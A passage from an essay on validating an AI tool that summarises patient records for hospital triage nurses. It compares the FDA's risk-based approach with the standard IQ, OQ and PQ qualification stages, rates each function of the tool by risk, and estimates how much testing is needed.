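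Skipping the test is sensible as long as nobody uses the reports to make quality decisions. If a manager starts using them to decide which complaints to investigate, the risk rating is wrong and nobody has tested the function. A risk-based method therefore depends heavily on an up-to-date description of intended use, which is hard to maintain for AI tools because users can easily give them new tasks.

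The four stages also give a team a standard list to work through, and the team has to justify leaving anything out. Under the FDA's 2026 method, the team starts from the failures it can foresee, so it may never consider an important one. The Toronto team looked for an explanation in the patients' ages before it thought of comparing image formats. A standard installation check would have included the format whether or not anyone expected a problem.

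### Applying the risk-based method to the triage summariser

The first decision is whether to count the nurse as a safeguard. In another FDA example, software orders materials for a production line, and a qualified person checks the materials before use. The FDA does not treat the software as high-risk, because that person should reject any wrong materials. A hospital could argue that its nurse provides the same protection.

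The comparison fails because the person on the production line examines the materials directly, whereas the nurse may read only the summary. If the summary omits a blood thinner, the nurse cannot tell from reading it. Burugupalli and colleagues would count human review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A busy nurse who has not opened the full record does not have enough information.

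VITAL's score alone would underrate the summariser. Summarising has an autonomy score of 2, which is multiplied by 1.25 if mistakes are partly reversible, by 1.25 again if the output is partly explainable, and by 3 for direct patient care. The result is 9.4, or moderate risk. Even the highest multipliers would give only 13.5, or high risk. But VITAL has a separate rule that any use in direct patient care is at least very high risk, and that rule decides the category here. VITAL is designed for drug development and says that other fields would need to recalibrate it, but the rule seems right for triage.

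With the summary rated as high-risk, the hospital can divide the rest of the application into functions:

| Function | Result of a failure | Risk | Risk-based check | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the record to the model | The model never receives some pages | High | Scripted tests with long records, failed lookups and unusual formats | IQ |
| Writing the summary | It omits a drug or allergy | High | Fixed set of records with a limit on omissions, then a silent run | OQ and PQ |
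| Warning about missing drugs | The nurse gets no warning | High | Scripted tests with drugs deliberately removed | OQ |
| Restricting who can edit the prompt | An untested edit changes every summary | High | Scripted tests for each type of user, plus attempts to get round the limits | IQ and OQ |
| Linking to the full record | The nurse cannot check the summary quickly | High | Nurses use it in a simulated shift | PQ |
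| Monthly usage report | Managers see the wrong totals | Not high | Supplier's test results and a short trial | OQ |
| Help page | Staff have to ask a colleague | Not high | None beyond installation | IQ |

The first row most closely resembles an FDA example in which a program collects data from several databases to look for quality trends. The FDA rates the database connections as high-risk because bad data could hide a safety problem. It does not rate access control as high-risk in its examples of training and project-management software, but the hospital should, because anyone who can edit the prompt can affect every patient.

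The help page can fail without affecting anything else, but the functions can't be divided much further because the same model chooses the facts, orders them and writes the headings. A prompt edit meant to improve the headings could cause the model to omit an allergy. Everything that passes through the model should count as one high-risk function, and the hospital should test all of it after a change to any part.

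Whichever method it follows, the hospital needs 299 suitable records without an omission to show with 95 percent confidence that the summary includes a patient's blood thinner at least 99 percent of the time. At ten minutes a record, a pharmacist would need about 50 hours to check them. The hospital therefore saves work mainly on the usage report, the help page and duplicate paperwork, which may amount to a few days.

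The supplier assessment could also be weaker than a full DQ. The FDA lets a manufacturer that cannot audit a software supplier consider certifications and documents about how the supplier develops and tests its products. A hospital that rents a general-purpose model may have little other evidence. A security certificate is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model omits drugs.

The hospital would do better to base the amount of testing for each of the summariser's functions on risk, while keeping the standard IQ inventory and replay check for everything that affects the summary. Those checks take little effort and can find faults that a team new to AI might not foresee. The hospital should still set pass marks in advance for the high-risk functions, but it does not need separate IQ, OQ and PQ reports for the help page.

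The risk-based method is most useful when the supplier updates its service. In an FDA example of rented online software, the supplier documents each automatic update and its own test results, and the manufacturer assesses the update and tests whatever it could have affected. If the summariser's supplier redesigns the usage report, the hospital can read the notes, try the new report and carry on. But if it replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat nearly all the high-risk tests, which is much the same work as starting again from IQ.
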